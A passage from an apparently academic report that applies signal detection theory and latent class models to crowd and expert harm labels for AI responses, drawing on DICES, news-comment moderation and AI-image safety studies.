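| Final | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.26 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The usual formulas then turn the estimated rates into d' and c. The final probabilities also improve on a majority vote. A response flagged by A and B but not D has an 88% chance of being harmful, while one flagged by A and D but not B has a 74% chance, although each has two flags out of three. A rater who flagged six in ten responses without reading them would have a d' of 0, even though the Rasch model's severity estimate could not distinguish that rater from A.

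The method needs at least three raters per response, or enough overlap among raters to compensate. Two raters produce only four combinations of labels, which is too few to determine four error rates and a prevalence. The method also can't identify which hidden class is the harmful one. Swapping the classes and all the rates fits the data just as well, so the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The most important assumption is that raters err independently within each class. If several raters miss the same coded insult, the algorithm will count their agreement as evidence that the response is benign.

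### Signal detection with hidden classes

The signal detection version keeps the hidden classes but describes each rater by a discrimination and a set of criteria. DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, applied it to essays and other written exam answers from the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that runs large exams. In a common form of the model,

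P(rater j's answer is k or lower, given class m) = Φ(c_jk − d_j × m)

where the classes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, d_j is the distance the rater perceives between neighbouring classes, and c_jk is the criterion between answers k and k + 1, measured from the mean of class 0.

With two classes and yes-or-no labels, DeCarlo's model is Dawid and Skene's in different units, and it gives the same d' and c. With graded labels, it has fewer unknowns, so each rater can contribute fewer labels. If essays belong to four quality classes and raters use four scores, Dawid and Skene's method needs 12 error rates for each rater, while DeCarlo's model needs one discrimination parameter and three criteria. DeCarlo compared designs in which every rater scores every item with balanced designs in which each rater scores only some of them. The partial designs are the realistic case for a large harm dataset.

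The drawback of this saving is that the model assumes a rater separates all neighbouring classes equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) relaxes this assumption and provides ways to test it. For harm labels with a middle category, the relaxed version could represent a rater who easily tells unsafe responses from controversial ones but confuses controversial responses with safe ones.

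DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, placed the signal detection model inside a hierarchical one, in which an examinee's ability first determines the class of the answer and the rater then perceives that class imperfectly. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* sets out an earlier model of the same kind, in which each piece of work has an ideal rating ξ and

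P(rater gives k) ∝ exp{ −[k − (ξ + σ)]² / (2ψ²) }

where σ shifts the rater's scores up or down and a smaller ψ means greater consistency. If the ideal rating and the label are each 0 for benign or 1 for harmful, this reduces to

log-odds of a flag = (ξ + σ − ½) / ψ²

so 1/ψ² plays the part of d' and −σ/ψ² the part of c, both in logits. Rater A has σ = +0.22 and B has σ = −0.22, with the same ψ. The source calls σ severity as well, but here a higher value means that the rater flags more readily, the reverse of α in the Rasch model.

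Separating strictness from inconsistency can change what an organisation should fix. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of essay scores with a model that includes both. Raters moved the typical grade by about 2 points out of 50, and a tenth of grades by 5 or more. Most of this came from inconsistent raters rather than harsh or generous ones. We don't know whether the same is true of harm raters, and a Rasch model alone would be poorly suited to testing it.

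### Strictness that everyone shares

In the Rasch model, only the difference between harmfulness and severity affects the predictions. Adding one logit to every rater's severity and every response's harmfulness leaves all the probabilities the same. The software therefore has to fix the zero by convention, for instance by setting the average severity to 0. If all the raters become stricter by the same amount, their severity estimates don't change, and the responses' estimated harmfulness rises instead.

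Sachdeva and Boudol encountered this problem when they had nine language models answer the hate speech questions. A scale fitted to the models' answers alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92), but it could not show whether the models as a group needed more evidence than people did. To compare the two scales, the researchers had to shift one until a chosen question had the same position on both.

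Dawid and Skene's method can do better in principle. In the example with A, B and D, it found A's criterion relative to the true labels, and it would have done so even if all three raters had been as strict as A, because the raters' false alarms fell on different benign responses. But strict raters are more likely to flag the same benign responses, the ones that look a little harmful, and the algorithm then classifies those responses as harmful.

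Suppose that a set has 80 clearly harmful responses, 80 clearly benign ones and 40 doubtful ones, and that experts label all the doubtful ones benign. Ten strict raters judge every response, and each flags 95% of the clearly harmful responses, 5% of the clearly benign ones and 90% of the doubtful ones. Against the experts' labels, every rater has a false-alarm rate of 0.33 and a c of −0.61. Without those labels, the algorithm classifies 120 responses as harmful and estimates a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a c of +0.07, so the raters' errors appear almost balanced even though all ten raters are strict.

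### Anchor items

To fix this, experts can label a small set of responses that every rater also judges. These anchor items tie the raters' scale to the experts'. The simplest way to do this in a Rasch analysis is to enter the experts as additional raters and set their average severity to 0. If everyone discriminates equally well, each rater's severity is then a criterion shift relative to the experts, in logits, and a negative value means that the rater flags more readily than the experts do. The anchors locate the crowd as a whole relative to the experts, and the much larger set of ordinary labels shows how far each rater is from the crowd.

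Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar for language models, using people as the standard. To estimate how much evidence each model needed compared with human raters, they had to fix the harmfulness of 70 heavily labelled reference comments, and the difficulty of each question, at the values from the human ratings. Among 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to need more evidence (a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of ability). But the human values came from crowd workers, so any strictness those workers shared is built into the scale.

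Anchors can be used with Dawid and Skene's method by fixing their labels and letting the algorithm infer the rest, but this works less well than one might expect. Suppose experts label 40 of the 200 responses in the constructed set: 16 clearly harmful, 16 clearly benign and 8 doubtful.

| How the analyst estimates the ten raters' criterion | H | F | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all 200 responses | 0.95 | 0.33 | −0.61 |
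| Dawid and Skene's method, no expert labels | 0.93 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Dawid and Skene's method, 40 labels fixed | 0.94 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| The 40 anchors alone | 0.95 | 0.33 | −0.61 |

Fixing the labels recovers only part of the strictness, because nearly every rater flags the other 32 doubtful responses and the algorithm still classifies them as harmful. It is safer to estimate the crowd's criterion from the anchors alone and use the remaining labels only to compare raters.

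The choice of anchors matters more than their number. Project managers often build test questions from responses with obvious answers, since nobody can dispute them. In the constructed set, anchors drawn only from the clear responses would give every rater a hit rate of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a c of 0. Even a large number of these anchors would not reveal the strictness the raters share. The anchors need to include doubtful responses in about the same proportion as the whole set.

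Even with well-chosen anchors, adding raters can't remove all the uncertainty. Averaging over 50 people reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but all 50 judge the same 40 responses, and a different 40 might have given a different result. If a project can get more expert time, a second batch of anchors will usually improve the estimate of the crowd's criterion more than a second batch of raters.

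## What comparisons of crowd raters with experts have found

When experts have labelled every item, an analyst can count hits and false alarms directly, without hidden classes or anchors. Few collections of AI responses have such labels, but the DICES set of 350 chatbot conversations does. In DICES, the majority vote of the crowd flagged fewer than half as many conversations as the experts did, contrary to the common expectation that lay raters flag too much. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), for example, warns that crowd workers may label more posts as hate speech than experts do.

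### The DICES conversations

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters, mostly people who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 had each judged all 350 conversations. The in-house experts, who normally write the guidelines for raters, had labelled half the conversations (175) unsafe, and a pool of five had verified each label.

Wang and colleagues compared the expert labels with the crowd's majority vote:

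| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

One sentence in their paper mistakenly describes the 4% as conversations that the crowd called safe and the experts called unsafe. The table gives 30% for that combination, and Aroyo and colleagues also report the 4% as conversations that only the crowd called unsafe.

The table gives a hit rate of 20/50 = 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 4/50 = 0.08. The signal detection measures follow from these two rates. They are calculations from the published table, not results that Wang and colleagues report:

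d' = z(0.40) − z(0.08) = −0.25 + 1.41 = 1.15

c = −½ (−0.25 − 1.41) = +0.83

The crowd majority was lenient. It disagreed with the experts on 119 conversations, and in 105 of those it failed to flag something the experts called unsafe. With 175 conversations of each kind, c has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from +0.66 to +0.99, so sampling error can't explain the leniency.

The choice of reference doesn't explain the difference in strictness either, because the experts come out stricter than the crowd whichever group is the reference. The crowd majority called 24% of the items unsafe and 76% safe. The experts flagged items making up 20 of those 24 percentage points and 30 of the 76. With the crowd majority as the reference, the experts have a hit rate of 0.83, a false-alarm rate of 0.39 and a c of −0.35.

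The table can't show a criterion shift relative to a typical expert, because DICES doesn't include each expert's own vote. If one objection from the five verifiers was enough to change a label from safe to unsafe, the final labels would be stricter than most of the experts who produced them, and part of the gap would come from that rule. An expert judging alone might then also have a positive c.

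### From the majority to a single rater

A majority vote of 104 people is a poor measure of how lenient any one of them is. Of the individual judgments, 33.1% were "unsafe", 60.7% "safe" and 6.2% "unsure". The majority vote flagged only 24% of conversations, because a conversation that 40% of raters flagged counts as safe.

Wang and colleagues also report a cross-kappa of 0.20 between the crowd and the experts. This statistic compares individual judgments from two groups instead of their majority votes, and it allows a rough estimate for a single rater. Since experts called half the set unsafe, chance disagreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.20 implies that the average hit rate exceeds the average false-alarm rate by about 0.20. The overall flag rate of 33.1% is the midpoint of the two. Together these give the second row of the table:

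| DICES crowd scored against expert labels | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 104 raters | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.15 | +0.83 |
| Average single judgment, "unsure" not a flag | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.56 | +0.45 |
| Average single judgment, "unsure" a flag | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.53 | +0.28 |

The average judgment is still lenient, but only about half as lenient as the majority vote. Both d' and c are measured in units of the spread of the evidence. Pooling 104 people removes much of the noise in individual impressions, which makes the unit smaller, so the same distances give larger values. The ratio of c to d' is similar in the first two rows (0.72 and 0.81), as expected if the majority had about the same threshold as its members but less noise. The single-judgment figures also combine raters with different criteria, and Niu and colleagues' analysis of five raters from this pool suggests that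 those criteria differ a lot.

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. The experts called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. A majority vote among only the White raters would have been a miss, even though nearly half of them flagged the reply.

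The third row of the table counts "unsure" as a flag and assumes that raters were unsure equally often about both kinds of conversation. That lowers c but doesn't make it negative. The rule for turning votes into a label can also determine whether a single conversation is flagged. In one conversation that the experts considered extreme, a user mocked the language of immigrant housekeepers and the chatbot answered blandly that people were getting better at translation. Of the raters, 49% chose "unsafe", 43% "safe" and 8% "unsure". This conversation is flagged if the most common answer becomes the label, but not if a flag requires more than half the votes.

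The leniency is more surprising because a single "yes" to any safety question counted as a flag. If a rater had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently, they would flag 28% of benign conversations, which is higher than the actual false-alarm rate of about 23%.

Careless rating does not explain the gap either, even though individual raters disagreed a great deal. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) reanalysed the ratings from 112 of the raters. When the raters were split at random into two halves, the shares of each half that flagged a given conversation correlated at 0.95. Another crowd of similar people, given the same questions, would probably have flagged almost the same conversations.

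### Lenient about bias, less so about advice

The overall c averages over several kinds of harm, and the way the crowd differed from the experts varied among them. When agreement was broken down by the reasons raters gave, it was highest for political affiliation (a cross-kappa of 0.40) and harmful content (0.31), and lowest for policy breaches (0.13).

How often each group cited a reason gives some indication of which group was stricter. Wang and colleagues found that experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, 24.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the crowd. For bias about gender or sexuality, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. The crowd more often cited harmful advice and "bot derogation", in which the chatbot goes along with a user's abuse. The crowd's leniency therefore came largely from conversations about bias. On advice, the crowd may have been as strict as the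 experts or stricter, but these frequencies are not false-alarm rates, so they can't confirm it.

Movva and colleagues found a similar division when they compared raters with GPT-4 instead of experts. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most raters had flagged as unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given innocuous advice, such as that honest communication helps a relationship. GPT-4 also rated as unsafe 21 conversations that most raters had considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or had answered a hateful remark neutrally instead of condemning it.

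How lenient the crowd appears depends on whose labels it is compared with. The crowd majority flagged six more conversations than GPT-4 did but 91 fewer than the experts. (The two analyses kept slightly different sets of raters, so the majority label may differ between them on a few conversations.) A developer who had only GPT-4's labels for comparison would have concluded that the crowd flagged conversations about as readily as GPT-4.

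On gendered and sexist conversations, the cross-kappa was only 0.08. Wang and colleagues checked whether raters were confused. If they had been, the share of raters who flagged would have varied widely from one such conversation to the next, as it did for conversations containing personal insults, but it varied relatively little. The raters mostly agreed with each other about this material but disagreed with the experts. This pattern fits either a higher threshold for sexism or a different idea of what sexism is. These call for different remedies, because lowering a threshold only helps if raters already see the sexist replies as the worse ones.

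Agreement with the experts differed less by raters' race or ethnicity than one might expect. The cross-kappa was 0.16 for White raters and between 0.20 and 0.22 for the other groups, and the confidence intervals for the groups' correlations with the expert labels mostly overlapped. White raters chose "safe" more often. In *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested for group differences by repeatedly shuffling the raters' demographic profiles but not their ratings, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. According to Movva and colleagues, that study found that White men were more likely than others to rate conversations safe. A crowd with more White men would therefore have had a somewhat higher c on the same 350 conversations.

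### Users and professional moderators

Lay people were also lenient in a more recent comparison, though it used comments that people wrote on a news site. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed ten comments from AOL's comment sections, two in each of five categories: violence, the exposure of private information, hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. An AI system had first decided whether to publish each comment at once or hold it for approval, and a paid moderator had later approved or blocked it. OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment sections, then asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay or be removed.

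Users and moderators both chose to publish in 3,027 cases and both chose to block in 1,637. Since users chose removal 2,910 times in 8,588 decisions, the two remaining cells follow by subtraction. In 2,651 cases the user would have kept a comment that the moderator had blocked, and in 1,273 cases the user would have removed one that the moderator had approved. Treating removal as the flag gives these calculated values:

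| Reference for the users' decisions | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moderators | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 | +0.42 |
| AI system ("hold" counted as harmful) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.52 | +0.32 |

Relative to the moderators, users were about as lenient as the average DICES judgment, but they discriminated much less well. Their d' of 0.24 means that a user shown one blocked and one approved comment would pick out the blocked one only 57% of the time.

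These figures are less precise than thousands of decisions would normally make them, because everyone judged the same ten comments. Users' removal rates ranged from 22% to 49% for the five blocked comments and from 9% to 55% for the five approved ones. Treating the comments as the sample gives a standard error of roughly 0.15 for c and 0.30 for d'. Users would probably be lenient with other comments too, but these data provide no good evidence that they could tell blocked comments from approved ones at all. When users supply the reference instead, the moderators' c is −0.04, almost balanced, so the direction of the difference is less certain than in DICES.

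A majority vote would have been even more misleading here, because it makes users look worse than chance, rather than like the weak judges with a lenient threshold that their individual decisions suggest. A majority of users wanted to keep each of the five comments that moderators had blocked. The only comment that a majority wanted to remove was a sexually explicit one that both the moderators and the AI system had let through. The majority's hit rate would therefore be 0 out of 5 and its false-alarm rate 1 out of 5.

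The comparison with the AI system shows again why flag rates are an unreliable measure of response bias. Users removed 34% of comments, while the AI system held 30%. Yet users' c relative to the AI system is positive, because they missed 52% of the comments it held and removed 28% of those it published. The AI system's decision was only a routing step before human review, so it is a weak standard for harm.

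The survey also recorded users' reasons, which matter more than any of these figures for interpreting "lenient". When users decided to keep a comment, they said in 38.2% of cases that it wasn't toxic, and in 34.8% that it was toxic or otherwise uncivil, but not enough to justify removal. They cited free speech in 7.8%. If the question had been whether the comment was toxic, users who gave the second reason would presumably have answered "yes". Adding those answers to the removals raises the users' flag rate from 34% to about 57%, above the moderators' blocking rate of 50%. Changing the question alone could therefore reverse the direction of the difference. This doesn't prove that users are strict about toxicity, because the moderators may also have considered some of the comments they approved toxic.

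The users were unpaid volunteers and, unlike the moderators, saw the text of the comments without the article or thread. Only one moderator had decided each case, so a single moderator's criterion could have affected a tenth or more of the reference labels.

### Evidence that lay raters flag more

The best-known evidence for over-flagging is Zeerak Waseem's 2016 comparison of amateur and expert annotators of Twitter posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites it for the claims that crowd workers agreed with one another less than experts did and may be more likely to call a post hate speech. It connects the second claim with "keyword-spotting", in which an untrained worker flags a post because it contains a slur or another alarming word.

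Keyword-spotting produces extra flags, but it isn't the same as a low threshold. In a constructed example, experts label 100 of 1,000 posts hateful. Alarming words occur in 60 of the hateful posts and 180 of the other 900. A rater who flags every post with such a word makes 240 flags, more than twice as many as the experts. Their hit rate is 0.60, their false-alarm rate is 0.20, their d' is 1.09 and their c is +0.29. The positive c indicates a strict threshold, because the rater misses 40% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Most of the 240 flags are still false alarms because most of the posts are harmless.

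The fact that amateurs labelled more posts hateful doesn't establish that they had a lower threshold for calling a post hateful. Without counts of hits and false alarms, sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) remain unknown for Waseem's annotators. If keyword-spotting is the main cause of the amateurs' extra flags, training them to read the context would help more than telling them to flag less.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. On average, five experts trained in safety policy and 32 lay raters judged each pair. For a quarter of the images, the majority of experts chose "safe" but the lay raters chose "unsafe". Rastogi and colleagues contrast this with the DICES conversations, where the experts leaned more towards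 "unsafe".

Calculating c from the quarter would also require the share of images that only the experts called unsafe. The quarter also depends on how lay ratings are converted into flags. Experts answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", while lay raters gave two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found the image themselves and one for how harmful others would find it. The researchers took the higher of each rater's two scores, then the most common value among the raters. Raters expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Men gave an average of 0.85 for themselves and 1.24 for others, and women gave 1.08 and 1.33. Using the higher score therefore makes lay raters look stricter than their own reactions would, as would a lower cut-off on the scale.

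The choice of images probably matters more. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) selected the 1,000 pairs in *Whose View of Safety?* from a public collection of more than 6,000. Participants in a contest had submitted every pair as unsafe, and five policy raters had then judged each one. The researchers wanted pairs on which views differ. Where they had more pairs than they needed, they counted the "unsafe" verdicts from the submitter and the five policy raters. They took pairs with three such verdicts first, then pairs with two, then pairs with four.

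The submitter always called the pair unsafe, so three "unsafe" verdicts mean that two of the five policy raters called it unsafe and three called it safe. The first choice was therefore images that the policy raters had narrowly judged safe. A new group of raters is bound to call some of these unsafe, even if it uses the same criterion as the policy raters.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that the share of people who would call an image unsafe varies evenly across images, from nobody to everybody, and that lay people and experts don't differ. The majority of a large crowd would then flag about 34% of the images that two of five experts flagged, and about 11% of those that one of five flagged. The opposite disagreement would occur among images that three experts flagged, where the majority of the crowd would call about 34% safe, but the selection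 gave those images a lower priority. The selection alone could therefore account for some of the reported quarter, but determining how much would require the same calculation on the real votes.

DICES has less of this problem. Choosing items because people disagreed about them affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but balancing a set on the expert label doesn't change either, since each is calculated within one expert category.

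### Where the studies differ

The kind of harm does not explain why lay raters are stricter than experts in some comparisons and more lenient in others. In the image study, lay raters saw bias in many images that experts had passed, and they passed many that experts considered violent. In the DICES conversations, experts saw more bias than lay raters did. Researchers at Google ran both studies and used lay pools balanced for age and ethnicity, so the raters' backgrounds are not an obvious explanation either.

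The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. DICES gave raters demanding definitions, describing unfair bias as content that incites hatred against a person or group, and harmful content as something that could directly cause serious and immediate harm. When a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe because of bias. Of the 104 raters, 70 called it safe, which is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the reply incites hatred. The image raters were asked only how harmful or offensive they or anyone else might find a picture.

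If this is right, some of the DICES crowd's leniency comes from the questions rather than the raters. One could test this by giving half of a new crowd the DICES questions and asking the other half simply whether the reply is harmful, using the same conversations and expert labels for both. A large difference in the criterion c between the halves would support the explanation.

Lay raters and experts may also have been considering harm to different people. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people annotate the safety of AI images, concludes that annotators need clearer guidance about whose harm they should judge. It also notes that safety evaluations in industry consider legal liability, which a lay rater has no reason to do. Liability might make experts strict about regulated goods, as with the fireworks in DICES, and less concerned about an unflattering picture of a secretary.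 It doesn't explain the experts' strictness about bias in the conversations as well.

The studies do not isolate any of these explanations because they differ in material, question, selection of items and method of combining ratings. Their reference labels also differ: DICES uses a verified verdict, the image study a vote of five, and Barnoy's study one moderator's decision. Lay raters do not always flag more than experts, but the evidence is not enough to predict whether a new group will flag more or less than experts on a new task.

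For AI text responses, the evidence on whether crowd raters flag more or less harm than experts comes almost entirely from DICES. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues knew of no other resource with expert labels and many lay ratings for every item. Developers' own figures could help, but there seem to be no public reports that count over-cautious crowd labels against an expert reference. Newer projects often leave out lay raters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used judgments of prompts in 60 languages from people with professional experience of AI safety or content moderation, and excluded crowd workers.

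That study's design would suit a comparison of lay raters with experts. Each language has a form with 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts, so researchers could give the same forms to lay raters and calculate both groups' hit and false-alarm rates in every language. Keeping each professional's answers separate would also provide the expert baseline that DICES lacks. With only 20 prompts of each kind, the results for one language would be imprecise however many people answered, and they would concern users' prompts, not a model's replies. Having raters judge 20 harmful and 20 benign replies in each language would come closer to the labels that developers use.

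## What a strict criterion reveals about the rater

A rater who flags more readily than the experts may believe that letting a harmful response through is much worse than flagging a harmless one, which could be a sensible view of the job. Signal detection theory can convert the rater's criterion into an estimate of how much worse the rater considers that mistake, provided that the rater is trying to keep the total damage from mistakes low. But several other causes can produce the same criterion, and yes-or-no labels alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

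### The criterion that minimises cost

In many judgments, the evidence is uncertain and one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of a scowling face, which may indicate anger or concentration, each calling for a different reaction.

Suppose that a missed harm is R times as bad as a false alarm. A rater has read a response and, given the evidence, it has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs 1 − p on average, in units of one false alarm, and passing it costs R × p. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

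p > 1 / (1 + R).

*Fairness On The Ground* illustrates the rule with a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. This doctor should treat any patient with more than a 20% chance of having cancer.

To turn the rule into a criterion, let π be the prevalence of harm. Before reading, the odds that a response is harmful are π / (1 − π). The evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which equals β at the rater's threshold. Costs are lowest if the odds at the threshold are 1 to R, so β should be (1 − π) / (πR). Since ln β = c × d', the best criterion is

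c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − π) / (πR)].

If half the responses are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is 0. If only 10% are harmful, the best c for a rater with A's d' of 1.81 is +1.22, because most responses that look slightly harmful will be benign. If a miss is also nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rarity of harm and the seriousness of missing it cancel out, and the best c is 0 again.

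A rater who discriminates poorly needs a more extreme criterion to act on the same priorities. On a balanced set with R = 2, the best c is −0.38 for a d' of 1.81 but −0.69 for Rater E, whose d' is 1. E would then flag 58% of the benign responses. A supervisor might think E worries much more about missing harm than the better rater does, although their priorities would be the same.

Solving the formula for R gives the implied cost ratio:

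R = [(1 − π) / π] × exp(−c × d').

For Rater A, the second factor is 1.98, and for Rater B it is 0.50. The first factor depends on prevalence, which greatly affects the answer:

| Prevalence the rater has in mind | A's implied cost ratio | B's implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 97 | 25 |

An analyst who uses the balanced set's true prevalence of 50% will conclude that A treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. But A may not have known that half the responses were harmful. If A has spent years moderating ordinary traffic and assumes that 10% are harmful, the same labels imply that A treats a miss as about 18 times as bad. Under the same assumption, even B, the more lenient rater, would be treating a miss as 4.5 times as bad.

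The DICES crowd was lenient compared with the experts, but that does not show that its members cared little about missed harm. The rough figures for an average single judgment (d' = 0.56, c = +0.45) imply that raters treated a miss as 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm if they expected half the conversations to be unsafe, and 2.3 times as bad if they expected a quarter to be.

Sampling error and the shape of the curves also add uncertainty, though much less than the assumed prevalence does. With 100 harmful and 100 benign responses, the 95% interval for A's ratio at 50% prevalence runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. If the harmful curve is 1.25 times as wide as the benign one, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.5.

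### Facebook's method for comparing groups of content

*Fairness On The Ground*, by a team at Facebook, applies this reasoning most fully to people who label content. The team wanted to check whether labellers treated posts from different groups of users alike when deciding if a post broke the rules on bullying and harassment. The paper describes the method but reports no results for actual labellers.

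For a sample of posts, an expert in the written policy supplies the reference label. The analyst calculates the hit and false-alarm rates for each group's posts, and from them t and d' in the usual way. Bayes' rule then gives the implied threshold, which is the probability of a violation at which the labeller starts to flag:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + R), where R = [(1 − π) / π] × exp(d'²/2 − t × d').

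This R is the same implied cost ratio as before, because t equals c + d'/2. For Rater A, the implied threshold is 34% if half the posts are violations and 5% if a tenth are. The team argues that labellers should have the same implied threshold for every group when a mistake is equally serious whichever group it affects. If a company wants to protect one group more, it should make that decision openly and then check that the thresholds differ as intended.

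The obvious alternative is to compare error rates between groups, but the paper gives several reasons not to. In its cancer example, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have the disease. Treating everyone whose risk is above 20% minimises the overall harm to each sex, yet it misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's. Equalising the miss rates would make at least one sex worse off without helping the other.

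A labeller's error rates can differ between groups even when the labeller weighs errors the same way for everyone. In a constructed example, a labeller with a d' of 1.81 treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm for all users. If 30% of one group's posts are violations, a labeller using the best criterion misses 21% of them and wrongly flags 16% of the other posts. If 10% of another group's posts are violations, the labeller misses 47% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. Someone who compared only error rates would suspect bias in one direction or the other.

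Error rates also depend on how many posts are easy to judge, so a group that posts many birthday greetings could have a low false-alarm rate even if labellers treat its doubtful posts harshly. And if a platform promised equal miss rates, members of a group who wanted to harass others could post large numbers of blatant insults. Labellers would catch these easily, which would lower the group's miss rate, and the platform would have to judge the group's other posts more leniently to make the rates equal again.

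The implied cost ratio is less sensitive to easy responses, but they still affect it. If Rater A's balanced set gained 900 obviously benign responses and A flagged none of them, A's false-alarm rate would fall from 30% to 3%. The implied ratio would rise from 2.0 to 3.9, even though A judged every doubtful response as before. It would rise because the adjustment for prevalence more than offsets the effect of the lower false-alarm rate.

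A more awkward problem is what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a labeller has A's hit and false-alarm rates for both groups of users, and so requires equally strong evidence to flag either group's posts. With 30% violations in one group and 10% in the other, the implied ratios are 4.6 and 18. By this method, the labeller would appear to consider missed bullying from the second group almost four times as bad. To get equal ratios, the labeller would have to flag the first group's posts on weaker evidence because that group breaks the rules more often. This would minimise the total harm from errors, but many people would call it prejudice. A developer who compared labels on responses about two religions would face the same choice.

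Besides the difficulty with three kinds of post, the paper acknowledges that it can't tell whether a low d' comes from posts that are hard to judge or from labellers making avoidable mistakes. A labeller biased against a group might care less about getting its posts right and rush through them, without leaning towards either mistake. The signal detection model has no term for the time spent on a decision. The team suggests that the drift-diffusion model, which extends signal detection theory to account for decision time, could add the cost of labelling time to the costs of the two mistakes.

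An implied cost ratio also may not match how the person making the decisions weighs the two kinds of error. In another version of the cancer example, the doctor treats women in the 25% risk category and above, and men in the 16% category and above. These choices imply cost ratios of 3 for women and 5 for men. The doctor may believe that a missed cancer is worse for men, or may overestimate men's risk.

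### Four explanations of the same shift

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The experts label the answer benign because the policy allows general safety information, but Rater A flags it. A may be unsure about the answer and afraid of letting harm through, or may assume that most responses in a safety task are harmful. A may also think that nobody should get this information from a chatbot, whatever the policy allows. Or the mention of an overdose may make the user seem suicidal to A, though not to the experts.

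In the first two cases, A sees the same evidence as the experts but applies a different criterion. The formula for R can't distinguish these cases, because the labels determine only the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds of harm. For A, this product is 1.98. A rater who considers both mistakes equally bad but expects 66% of the responses to be harmful would label them as A does.

If A has a wider concept of harm, the extra flags are mistakes only by the experts' definition. *Just a strange pic* found many signs of wider concepts in 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images. The raters objected to distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that didn't match the prompt, which the safety categories didn't cover. Only 17% of the ratings had comments, and a third of the raters never left one, so the comments show that wider concepts exist but not how common they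 are.

One image in that study shows how evidence can look stronger to some people. The prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and 28 annotators marked the picture as violent, while 4 chose "not harmful". Some commented that it showed a man covered in blood. Others knew it was paint but expected people who hadn't read the prompt to see blood. Both groups would look strict if the reference label were "safe", but only the first group had misread the picture.

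Culture can affect ratings through any of these routes. Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021), in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media*, treat the labelling of toxic posts as a signal detection problem in which culture influences the decision criterion. In one of their examples, however, culture affects how the reader interprets the evidence. A Western reader may take the word "jihad" as a sign of radicalism, although it also appears in benign religious texts. Such a text would look more dangerous to that reader than it is, wherever their criterion lies.

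Simple algebra shows why the labels can't settle the matter. Suppose that every response, harmful or benign, looks worse to the rater by an amount b. The two curves move up together, and the rates become

H = Φ(d' + b − t)

F = Φ(b − t).

Subtracting z(F) from z(H) still gives d', while the criterion becomes

c = t − b − d'/2.

The threshold t and the shift b affect the labels only through t − b, so raising all the evidence by 0.38 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.38. Rater A may have a threshold of 0.52 and see what the experts see, or have a threshold of 0.90, halfway between the original curves, and see everything as 0.38 worse. Either way, A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30.

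In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Ten simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were "long" or "short". The tails changed the apparent length by 13% in either direction, and the observers always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm. The illusion changed c but not d', even though the threshold stayed at 6 cm. When the researchers removed the illusion and moved the threshold instead, they got similar values of c and d'.

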